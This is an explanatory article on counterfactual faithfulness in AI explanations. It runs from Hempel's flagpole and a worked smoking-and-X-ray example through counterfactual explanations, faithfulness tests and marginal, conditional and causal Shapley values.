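# Counterfactual faithfulness in AI explanations, and whether explanations should include causal information about their conclusions

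## What can "why did the system conclude that?" mean?

Counterfactual faithfulness is a standard for judging explanations of artificial intelligence (AI) systems' conclusions. Suppose a bank's system turns down a loan application, and the bank explains that the applicant's income was too low. The explanation is counterfactually faithful if a higher income would have changed the result. If the system would have refused this applicant at any income, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

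A conclusion here is whatever a system outputs about a case, such as a diagnosis, a credit score or an answer to a question. Most current systems produce their conclusions with a model, a mathematical function that turns an input (the facts about the case) into an output. Developers usually fit this function to a large number of examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and the result can be very hard to interpret. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes such models as black boxes with millions of interdependent internal values, possibly too complex for anyone to understand completely.

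Researchers have therefore put much of their effort into post-hoc explanations, which describe after the fact how a model behaved and why. A post-hoc explanation may be a sentence in ordinary language, a picture that highlights the influential parts of the input, or a simpler model that imitates the original for cases close to the one at hand. People can use the simpler model to ask "what if" questions, but Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that it can mislead anyone who does not know where it stops matching the original.

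### Reasons for believing and causes

When a system concludes that a patient has lung cancer, the patient may ask "why?" to find out what in the medical record led to that conclusion, or to find out what caused the cancer. The two questions are easy to confuse because the same fact sometimes answers both.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished why-questions that seek an explanation of something already taken to be true from "reason-seeking" or "epistemic" ones, which ask for grounds for believing it. One of his examples is the remark "He must have died of a heart attack". A listener who asks "Why?" probably wants the evidence, not an account of how arteries become blocked.

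This difference in what the questions take for granted matters for AI because systems make mistakes. If a system reports cancer in a healthy patient, we can ask why it reported cancer, but not why the patient has it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist that people should be able to interpret a model's incorrect predictions as well as its correct ones.

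Hempel's epistemic question is close to the one people ask an AI system, but it is a little too broad. A biopsy would be an excellent ground for believing that the patient has cancer, but if the system had no access to the biopsy, then the biopsy is not part of why the system reported cancer. The patient wants to know which grounds actually produced this output. This question is itself causal, with the output as the effect, and a fact can cause the output without causing the disease.

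Hempel also argued that a good explanation of why something happened always supplies potential grounds for believing that it happened, because it must show that the event was to be expected. But grounds for believing something need not explain it. He observed that measurements can give excellent grounds for believing that the earth's magnetic field varies over the day without explaining why it does.

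The best-known illustration is a flagpole example that Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, credits to his colleague S. Bromberger. A flagpole stands upright on level ground and spans an angle of 45 degrees when seen from a point on the ground 80 feet away, so it must be 80 feet high. Nobody would say that these facts explain why the pole has that height. An explanation would have to involve the people who put it up.

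Philosophers now usually illustrate this with a pole and its shadow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* does. Given the sun's angle and the laws of light, one can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the length. Both calculations are valid, but only the first explains its result. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this is because the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. The shadow's length is an evidential reason for the pole's height, meaning a fact that makes a conclusion more probable whether or not it causes what is concluded.

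The example was awkward for Hempel, the main proponent of the "covering law" theory according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*. In its basic form, the theory treats an explanation as a deduction from general laws and particular facts, and the calculation from shadow to pole is such a deduction. Hempel considered the natural reply that people can change the shadow by changing the pole but cannot change the pole by changing the shadow. He rejected it for the version with the viewing angle, arguing that people can change the angle at will by changing the height of the pole, and that the height has then trivially changed too.

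His objection no longer holds if "changing" a variable means intervening on it, which is setting its value from outside without altering whatever normally determines it. Sawing the top off the pole shortens the shadow, but it is an intervention on the pole. One could intervene on the shadow by holding a board beside the pole so that the shadow reaches further across the grass, which leaves the pole's height unchanged.

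Hempel also discussed Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that are an early symptom of measles. A doctor who sees them can predict the fever that follows, but it would be odd to say that the patient developed a fever because of the spots. Hempel did not regard the case as decisive against his theory. He suggested that a local injection of a little measles virus might produce the spots without the full disease, in which case there is no strict law that the disease follows the spots. In present-day terms, the injection is roughly an intervention on the spots, and if no fever followed it, that would be evidence that the spots do not cause the fever.

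### A worked example: smoking and an abnormal X-ray

A small invented system makes the distinction exact. The system receives two facts about a patient: whether the patient smokes, and whether a chest X-ray looks abnormal. Its model is a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, together with the probabilities of each variable given the variables whose arrows point to it. Here one arrow runs from smoking to lung cancer and another from lung cancer to an abnormal X-ray. The probabilities are made up for ease of calculation:

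- P(cancer | smoker) = 0.10, which means that 10% of smokers have lung cancer
- P(cancer | non-smoker) = 0.01
- P(abnormal | cancer) = 0.9
- P(abnormal | no cancer) = 0.05

The system reports cancer if the probability of cancer, given both inputs, is above 0.5.

Consider 1,000 smokers. Of these, 100 have cancer, and 90 of the 100 have an abnormal X-ray. The other 900 do not have cancer, but 45 of them have an abnormal X-ray anyway. That makes 135 smokers with abnormal X-rays, 90 of whom have cancer, or about 67%. As a formula:

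P(cancer | smoker, abnormal) = (0.10 × 0.9) / (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.090 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

The same calculation covers the other possible patients.

| Patient | Probability of cancer | Does the system report cancer? |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker, abnormal X-ray | 0.090 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67 | Yes |
| Smoker, normal X-ray | 0.010 / 0.865 ≈ 0.01 | No |
| Non-smoker, abnormal X-ray | 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15 | No |
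| Non-smoker, normal X-ray | 0.001 / 0.9415 ≈ 0.001 | No |

One thing depends counterfactually on another if it would have been different had the other been different. For the smoker with an abnormal X-ray, the system's conclusion depends on both inputs. The probability would have been about 0.01 if the X-ray had been normal and about 0.15 if the patient had not smoked, both below 0.5. So "because the patient smokes" and "because the X-ray is abnormal" are both correct answers to why the system reported cancer.

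Which answer is more useful depends on the comparison the person asking has in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences and finds that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. A doctor who asks why the system reported cancer in this smoker but not in the last one needs to know about the difference in their X-rays. If the last patient was a non-smoker with a similar X-ray, the doctor needs to know about the smoking.

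Only smoking, however, causes cancer. Suppose the network's arrows correctly describe causes and nothing outside the network affects both smoking and cancer. If people who would have smoked never start, their rate of lung cancer falls from 10% to 1%. Suppose instead that a technician's mistake makes every smoker's X-ray look abnormal. Their rate of cancer stays at 10%, but the system, which receives only the word "abnormal" from the X-ray, gives each of them a 0.67 probability of cancer and reports that they have it.

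The calculation does not even depend on smoking being a cause of lung cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different causal structures can imply the same statistical relationships. Those relationships alone cannot distinguish a chain in which A causes B and B causes C from a structure in which B causes both A and C. One could therefore build a second, medically absurd network in which lung cancer causes both smoking and abnormal X-rays. If its probabilities were fitted to the same population, it would give every patient in the table exactly the same result.

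The network also has no variable for how smoke damages lung cells. If researchers discovered that the damage happened in a different way, the four probabilities could stay the same, in which case every conclusion would too. Hempel used the same disease to make a related point in 1962. He wrote that statistical evidence supported the claim that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, although nobody could yet state the causal laws involved.

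Knowledge about cell damage is domain causal information, meaning knowledge of what causes what in the subject matter (here, medicine) rather than of what drives the model's output. The patient may well want to hear this most, but it does not explain why the system reported cancer. Mittelstadt and colleagues take requests for explanation in AI to concern a particular model or decision, and to call for, at most, the causal relationships among that model's own variables. On that view, people who ask for an explanation are not asking for an account of cell damage. Whether that view is too narrow is a separate question from whether the explanation is faithful.

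### Faithfulness and plausibility

Anyone can check an explanation against a calculation with four probabilities written on a page, but nobody can check one against the workings of a black box, so people may be tempted to judge it by how good it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this confuses faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the conclusion, with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

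An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the X-ray system came with this explanation: "Years of smoke have damaged the cells lining the patient's airways, and the X-ray shows the resulting tumor." Many doctors would find that convincing, and it might be true of the patient. But it is wrong about the system, which used no information about cells or tumors and did not check for one. The explanation "0.090 divided by 0.135 is more than 0.5" is faithful but would persuade almost nobody.

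Developers can easily build a system with this defect by training a separate component on explanations that people have written. The component learns to produce the kind of explanation a person would give, but Jacovi and Goldberg observe that nothing guarantees the explanation matches what the model did. They are especially worried about cases such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give in such cases.

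Asking people to rate explanations does not help establish whether they are faithful, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, but they would learn nothing from the highlighting about how the model reached its answers.

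They also doubt that any explanation will be faithful in every case. Because an explanation simplifies, it will misdescribe the model on some inputs, so they recommend asking how faithful it is, and for which inputs, instead of demanding a yes or no. This remains difficult to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making process directly, so they still rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The counterfactual approach examines what the model does when the input changes. Its underlying idea, according to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs.

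Two questions remain. The first is what makes an explanation of an AI system's conclusion counterfactually faithful, and how to find out whether it is. The second is whether the explanation should also include the causes of the thing concluded, such as the effect of smoke on lung cells, even when the system didn't use that knowledge to reach its conclusion.

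## What does counterfactual faithfulness require?

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) used the term "counterfactual faithfulness" for one of two properties they wanted explanations of AI decisions to have. These legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists were studying how society could hold AI systems to account, and began with the explanations that US law already demands from people.

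### Origins in law

The group found little consistency in when the law demands an explanation. If a badly designed product injures someone, the manufacturer can owe damages regardless of its reasons for the design. Before 1969, American couples had to show that one spouse had done something wrong, such as adultery, to get a divorce, but every state now lets them divorce without giving a specific reason. A judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge any error, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. In most discrimination cases, the defendant has to offer an explanation only after the plaintiff has produced some evidence of intentional bias. In jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to require an explanation.

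There was more consistency in what people want to learn when they do ask for an explanation, which is usually whether and how certain inputs affected the outcome. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore proposed a governing principle: an explanation should allow an observer to determine how far a particular input decided or influenced the output. To do so, it has to answer at least one of three questions:

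- What were the main factors in the decision? The answer might confirm that a court considered a child's interests in a custody case.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This is most useful when a factor has both proper and improper uses. Their example is race in college admissions.
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one? A bank may properly consider income, but it should not rely on income to different degrees in apparently similar cases.

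A "local explanation", which explains one decision rather than the system's overall behavior, can identify the main factors in that decision. For example, one applicant may be refused because of payment history and another because of low income. To answer the questions about changed factors and differing cases, an explanation also needs counterfactual faithfulness, which "encodes the fact that we expect the explanation to be causal".

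The group expects this because of how people use explanations. If a bank tells an applicant that income determined its refusal, and their income then rises, they can reasonably expect to get the loan. "Causal" here refers to what made the bank's system refuse, whether or not low income causes people to default on their loans.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues expected an explanation to hold only in related situations. For example, an explanation in a malpractice case about a frail, elderly patient might well apply to a slightly less frail elderly patient, but nobody would expect it to apply to a young cancer patient.

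Investigators can check an explanation's counterfactual faithfulness without looking inside the system, so the company can keep its trade secrets. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, they can submit the same application with only the race changed and compare the results. The check is harder if the system receives a photograph, because they would need a second face that differs only in the relevant respect. It can also miss indirect effects. A system can infer someone's gender from shopping data, so changing only the recorded gender might make no difference.

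To define faithfulness formally, the group imagined a separate explanation system that produces a rule people can understand. The rule predicts the AI system's output, and it is faithful if its prediction still matches that output when the input changes slightly. This makes faithfulness measurable, but the result depends heavily on which changes one tests. For an applicant with almost no income, the rule "always refuse" would match the bank's system after every small change, but it would not identify any reason for the refusal.

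### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation gives the actual values of some variables, alternative values for them, and the output the system would have produced with those alternatives if everything else had stayed the same. Wachter et al. wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

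Wachter and colleagues adapted the idea from the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues changed this condition to "If q were false, S would not believe p", where S is a person and q may be a different fact from p. In that case q explains why S believes p. For example, if someone trusts a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness.

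They concluded that one can make such statements "without knowledge of any causal relationship between q and p". This is compatible with the demand that explanations be causal, because the two claims concern different relationships. The star sign must affect the belief that the stranger is trustworthy, but it need not affect the stranger's trustworthiness, just as Koplik spots can be a reason to report measles without causing the disease.

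To find counterfactual explanations automatically, Wachter and colleagues turned the usual training procedure around. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, until its outputs fit the examples. To find a counterfactual, one keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Suppose that the model f received the input x, and that someone wants to know what would have produced the output y′. The procedure looks for a changed input x′ that solves

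min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and d(x, x′) measures how far the new input is from the original. λ sets their relative importance. One solves for x′, then increases λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. The result is only approximately the nearest input that gives the desired output, because the search can get stuck. The researchers therefore started it from several random points and kept the best answer.

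Their preferred distance divides the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies in the data, then adds up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few variables and are therefore easier to understand.

They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Even this network had 941 weights. They asked what would have had to be different for the network to predict an average grade for a student. For one black student with an LSAT score of 28, the answer was a score of 33.5 and being white. For a white student with a score of 18.3, the answer was a score of 34.9, with no change of race.

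The black student's counterfactual is evidence that the prediction depended on race, but the white student's is not evidence that race was irrelevant. As Wachter and colleagues warned, a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on. A true counterfactual can therefore leave out the factor someone most needs to know about.

The procedure also ignores how the variables affect one another. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, it produced statements such as that a patient's score would be 0.51 if their two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3. This describes the score the network would give, and a doctor could not infer from it that changing the patient's insulin would change the risk of diabetes. Wachter and colleagues accepted that medical professionals choosing a treatment might need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model. They left out causal models because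 such models are hard to build and explain, and because counterfactuals can be useful without them.

### The criterion stated exactly

An explanation of any form can imply claims like these. "Your income was too low" contains no "if", but it implies that the result would have been different at some higher income. The criterion can therefore apply to explanations in general:

An explanation implies claims of the form "if the input were x′, the output would be y′". It is counterfactually faithful to the extent that these claims are true of the system.

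If f is the system and C is the set of pairs (x′, y′) that the explanation implies, then

faithfulness = the share of pairs in C for which f(x′) = y′

One can weight some pairs more heavily than others, for example because those inputs are more common. The claims may also be about outputs that stay the same. "Your age made no difference" implies that the system would also have refused an otherwise identical applicant of a different age.

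*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) calls a collection of such statements a "counterfactual theory" and notes that every deep learning model has one that describes it. A large model's complete theory would be far too long to read, so an explanation has to select a small part of it or summarize it.

The criterion says "to the extent that" because summaries have exceptions. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, objecting to researchers' habit of rejecting an explanation method because of a single counterexample. They suggested measuring faithfulness separately for different tasks, because a method might faithfully explain how a model judges the tone of movie reviews but not how it answers questions.

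Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, expressed the degree of faithfulness as a probability. Suppose a system labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and the explanation is that it contains a zebra. The explanation's "sufficiency" is the probability that the system also labels other photographs containing zebras "savannah", among those it meets in practice. This probability depends on where people use the system, so an explanation of an animal recognizer might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

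However, sufficiency tests only part of what people usually mean by "because". If a system labeled every photograph "savannah", the zebra explanation would have a perfect sufficiency of 1, even though removing the zebra would never change the label. To be counterfactually faithful, the explanation must also be right about what happens without the zebra.

The hardest part of applying the criterion is deciding what an explanation implies. Strictly, the £45,000 statement concerns one income, but most applicants would also assume that the bank would lend to them at £50,000, and perhaps that it would refuse them at £44,000. Dasgupta and colleagues interpret a nearest counterfactual as a claim that every input closer to the original gets the original output. This is reasonable, but the bank may not have intended it. Two people who count different claims can apply the same formula to the same explanation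 and get different scores.

An explanation can also score highly without being informative. "The system would refuse an identical application" is true of any system that always treats identical inputs alike, so the applicant learns nothing from it.

Finally, the criterion concerns only the system's outputs. If two systems give the same output for every possible input, any explanation is equally faithful to both, however differently they work inside. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two such systems use the same reasoning process, which is open to doubt.

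### Three explanations of one cancer report

The invented X-ray system shows how the criterion works. It reports cancer for smokers with abnormal X-rays and for nobody else. Here are three explanations a hospital might give a smoker with an abnormal X-ray.

"The system reported cancer because your X-ray is abnormal. With a normal X-ray, it would not have done so." This explanation implies that the system would not report cancer in a smoker with a normal X-ray. That implication is true, so the explanation is faithful. It omits smoking but does not rule out that smoking mattered.

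Suppose an AI system's diagnosis comes with this explanation: "The system reported cancer because your X-ray is abnormal. Your smoking made no difference." The explanation implies that the system would have reported cancer in a non-smoker with the same X-ray, which is false. One of its two claims is true, so it scores one half. Knowing which claim is false is more useful than the score, because a doctor who believed the explanation would mispredict the system's output for every non-smoker with an abnormal X-ray.

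A patient might be told, "The system reported cancer because of your overall risk profile." This doesn't make clear whether a normal X-ray or not smoking would have changed the result. The formula can't score the explanation because it makes no definite claims to check. Being untestable is a different fault from being false, though the patient may not notice either.

Dasgupta and colleagues require that it be possible to tell whether an explanation applies to another case. They also showed that an explanation can be too specific to test. They compared four ways of highlighting words to explain a model's judgments of movie reviews. Highlighting the word with the greatest weight in the model gave an estimated sufficiency of 0.71. A published method called Anchors reached 0.61, and always highlighting the first word reached 0.48. When they highlighted every word, no two reviews shared an explanation,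 so there was nothing to compare and the estimate was 0, even though the true value under their definition was 1.

Explanations often rank reasons too. "Mainly because of the X-ray, and partly because of the smoking" implies that the X-ray had the larger effect. This ranking is correct, because a normal X-ray would have lowered the probability from 0.67 to 0.01, while not smoking would have lowered it only to 0.15. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) introduces the term "order-faithfulness" for getting such rankings right and treats it as necessary for faithfulness. An explanation can meet this condition without getting the sizes of the effects right.

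### Testing by editing the input

With only four kinds of patient, researchers can check every claim against a table. A system that reads text or images has too many possible inputs for that, so they have to choose some to test. A common method is to delete the parts of the input cited as important in an explanation and see whether the output changes.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, pointed out a flaw in this test. Take two reviews that are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad". A model judges the first positive and the second negative, and each explanation correctly picks out the last word. Deleting that word leaves the same text in both cases. The model must judge this text positive or negative, so for one review the output will not change, and the test will wrongly count the explanation as a failure.

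They proposed replacing the important parts of the input instead of deleting them. For example, if a model predicts that someone is a student, and the explanation is that the person is aged 10 to 16, an evaluator tries other age groups, keeping everything else the same, until the prediction changes. An explanation method's score is the share of cases in which the output changed, divided by the average size of the edit, so a method scores well if small edits often change the output.

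To find out whether this score measures faithfulness, Ge and colleagues used a simple model whose important features they could read off directly. They ranked six explanation methods by how many of these features each one found, then checked how many of the 15 possible pairs of methods each test put in the same order. On income data, the editing test ordered all 15 pairs correctly. The best deletion test ordered 13 correctly, and a deletion test that, like the basic editing test, used only the model's final outputs ordered 11 correctly. On movie reviews, the editing test ordered 14 pairs correctly and the best deletion test 13.

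These results favor editing, but the difference is only one or two pairs, and one simple type of model may not be representative. For the movie reviews, the researchers searched for edits among the numbers that represent words inside the model, so the edit they found may not correspond to an actual word.

*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that the test of Ge and colleagues works only for explanations that pick out parts of the input. If the explanation is a sentence, someone must first work out what it implies. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues did this for models that answer questions about images. They extracted the visual details cited in a model's explanation, changed those details in the image, and found that the model's new answer and explanation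 often did not fit the new image.

Researchers have used similar edits on real chest X-rays. Technicians often place a small marker on the patient to show left and right, and its style differs between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that a neural network could identify an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time for two large American institutions, partly by detecting these markers. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one institution and 1.2% of those from the other, so a model could predict pneumonia quite well by recognizing the hospital.

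DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether models use such shortcuts. They trained models to detect COVID-19 in the same way as several published systems, then swapped the markers between X-rays of patients with and without the disease. Adding a marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the models' estimated odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

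Suppose a hospital explained one of these models' conclusions by saying that only the appearance of the lungs mattered. That would imply that changing the marker makes no difference, but the experiment shows that it does. We still can't conclude from the experiment that the marker alone decided any particular diagnosis, since a change in the odds may be too small to reverse the conclusion.

Newer models may have the same problem. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds signs of a chosen disease to an existing chest X-ray. The edits affected diagnostic models' predictions for every disease tested, including diseases whose signs the researchers had not added.

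### Plausibility, accuracy and counterfactual form

The formula does not include an explanation's plausibility. People's understanding of the explanation matters only earlier, when someone decides which claims it implies.

Faithfulness is also separate from the accuracy of the conclusion. The formula compares an explanation's claims with what the system would output, not with what is true of the patient. In the invented example, 45 of the 135 smokers with abnormal X-rays do not have cancer, but "Because your X-ray is abnormal" is just as faithful for them as for the 90 who do. For the same reason, Ge and colleagues did not use the correct answers in their test. A system can also be right for a bad reason. Zech and colleagues found that, on the combined X-rays of the two institutions, ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

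A counterfactual explanation can itself fail to be counterfactually faithful. A language model might explain its assessment of a patient by saying that it would have predicted a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. This claim about the model may be false. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that when researchers asked leading language models to explain their predictions in this way, the changes the models proposed nearly always altered the prediction but were much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually proposed one that did not alter the prediction.

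The search procedure of Wachter and colleagues avoids such false claims because it runs the model on the changed input before reporting the result. But *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that this kind of agreement with the model is not enough for faithfulness. One concern is that changing an image's pixels by amounts too small for people to see can completely change the output of many image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that the methods for finding these changes are essentially the same as their own. "If these pixels had been slightly brighter, the system would not have reported a tumor" could therefore be true while revealing almost nothing about how the system usually detects tumors.

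Recent work therefore sets stricter conditions for calling a counterfactual faithful. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires that the changed image be realistic, that very similar images also receive the new output, and that the change follow the main direction in which the model's output varies near the original image. Researchers cannot check these conditions directly for complex images, so the paper uses indirect tests, such as whether the edited image also changes a separate classifier's output. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) sets similar conditions for models that classify graphs (networks of connected points), because a search for counterfactuals may exploit a local quirk that does not represent the model's wider behavior.

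These conditions fit the general criterion if an explanation implies more than the single counterfactual it contains. Someone who is told that the system would have classified a patient's X-ray as healthy without a certain shadow will expect it to classify a slightly different X-ray without the shadow as healthy too. If the system would report disease in the second X-ray, the explanation has given the listener a false expectation, even though its statement about the first X-ray is true.

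## Which changes to the input should count?

Suppose a bank's system bases its loan decisions on income alone, although the application form also asks for a postcode. The town has two postcodes. Everyone in one has a high income, and everyone in the other has a low one. Whether a successful applicant would still have got the loan with the other postcode depends on what else changes. If a clerk had typed the other postcode and changed nothing else on the form, the system would still have approved the loan. If the applicant had been someone from the other postcode, their income would have been low and the system would have refused.

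Both answers are right because they concern different changes. We therefore can't judge whether "your postcode mattered" is counterfactually faithful until we specify which changed inputs to compare with the original and what stays the same in them.

The same ambiguity affects any claim that an input is irrelevant. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several meanings: the model's output never changes with the input, the input carries no information about the real outcome, predictions are just as good without it, or intervening on it has no effect on the outcome. They argue that no single definition is correct, because each answers a different question. The bank's system ignores the postcode, but the postcode still helps to predict who will repay if income does.

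### Shapley values

Many explanations give each input a share of the credit for the output. Shapley values are a popular way to calculate these shares. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In AI, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

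The calculation starts from the average output and reveals the inputs one at a time, noting how far each one moves the expected output. The effect of an input can depend on which others came before it, so one repeats this for every possible order and takes the average:

credit for input i = average over all orders of [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected output given only those inputs. The credits always add up to the whole difference.

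Calculating v(S) is difficult because the bank's model cannot run on a postcode alone and also needs an income. The marginal method draws the missing inputs from the whole population, which removes any correlation between them and the known inputs. The conditional method preserves that correlation by drawing only from people who match the known inputs.

In the loan example, let a high income and the postcode that goes with it both be 1, and a low income and the other postcode both be 0. The output equals the income value, with 1 meaning approval. If half the town lives in each postcode, the average output is 1/2. A successful applicant's output is 1, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to share out.

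With the marginal method, revealing the postcode leaves the missing income at its average, so the expected output stays at 1/2. Revealing the income always raises it to 1, so income gets all the credit and the postcode gets none.

With the conditional method, revealing the postcode first raises the expected output to 1, because everyone with that postcode has a high income, and revealing income afterwards adds nothing. If income is revealed first, it gets the whole increase instead. Averaging the two orders gives each input 1/4, so the postcode gets half the credit for the decision even though the system ignored it.

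### Faithful to the model or to the data?

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use an abstract version of this example to argue that the conditional method is wrong. They distinguish a fact about a person from the corresponding input to the algorithm. Someone can change the input without changing the fact, as the clerk did, and should do so to find out what the algorithm responds to. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output.

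They also compared the two methods on linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. They took an input's correct credit to be its weight times the difference between its value and the average, and the marginal method came closer to this. But Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The experiment could hardly have favored the conditional method, so the case for the marginal method depends on the argument about inputs and facts.

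The main objection to the marginal method is that it runs the model on what some researchers call "impossible data points". In the loan example, these include low-income people in the high-income postcode, where there are none. The bank's simple rule handles them without trouble, but a complicated model may behave strangely on combinations that never appeared in its training data. The credits would then partly reflect behavior that no applicant will encounter.

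Chen and colleagues concluded that the right method depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking used marginal Shapley values. This procedure changes inputs without adjusting correlated ones, so it favors the marginal method by design. But it also suits an applicant who wants to know what the lender's model responds to.

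Their second test concerned scientific discovery. They took measurements of gene activity from patients with a blood cancer and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model they trained tends to use only a few genes from a correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it assigned importance to informative genes that the model had left out. But the marginal method did about as well when they switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

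Conditional credit can also expose a hidden proxy. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). The conditional method still gave BMI some credit because it correlates with inputs the model did use. An auditor could use the same method to look for proxies for an excluded characteristic such as race, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simply checking for correlations would work too.

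The conditional method is therefore safe for counterfactual faithfulness only if nobody takes its credits to mean that changing an input would change the output. Practice has moved towards the marginal method. Recent releases of the widely used tool TreeSHAP apply it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, and they want researchers to report which one they used. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six ways to assign credit. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

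### Letting a change spread

The marginal method never lets a change in one input affect another, while the conditional method adjusts every correlated input to match. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed changing only the other inputs that the change would affect in reality. For example, a change of season would also change the temperature, but a change in temperature would leave the season as it was.

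One test of causal Shapley values used a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. The marginal method attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, so its two explanations were nearly the same. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of the predictions to the season, and their two explanations differed because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

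Applied to the loan example, the causal method gives an answer that depends on how the town works:

| Method | Credit to income | Credit to postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if income determines where people live | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal, if where people live determines their income | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If people choose a district they can afford, moving someone across town does not change their income, so the postcode gets no credit. If the better district has all the well-paid jobs, moving there raises a person's income, so the postcode gets some of the credit. As with the two networks for smoking and lung cancer, the data alone cannot show which is true. Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on four causal structures that all produce the same data. The marginal and standard conditional methods each gave a single answer for all four structures,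 while the causal values differed.

The causal method therefore requires knowledge from outside the model. Heskes and colleagues accept that a complete causal account is rarely available, and their version needs only a rough ordering, such as season before weather, and some judgment about why the remaining inputs are correlated. They argue that the results are closer to how people explain things, but left testing this on users to future studies. In the last row of the table, the postcode gets credit even though the system still ignores it. That credit is accurate for someone considering a move across town, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether a typing error in the postcode affected the result.

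### From credit to decisions

An applicant usually cares more about the decision than about the model's numerical score behind it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) showed that an input can have a large effect on the score without changing the decision.

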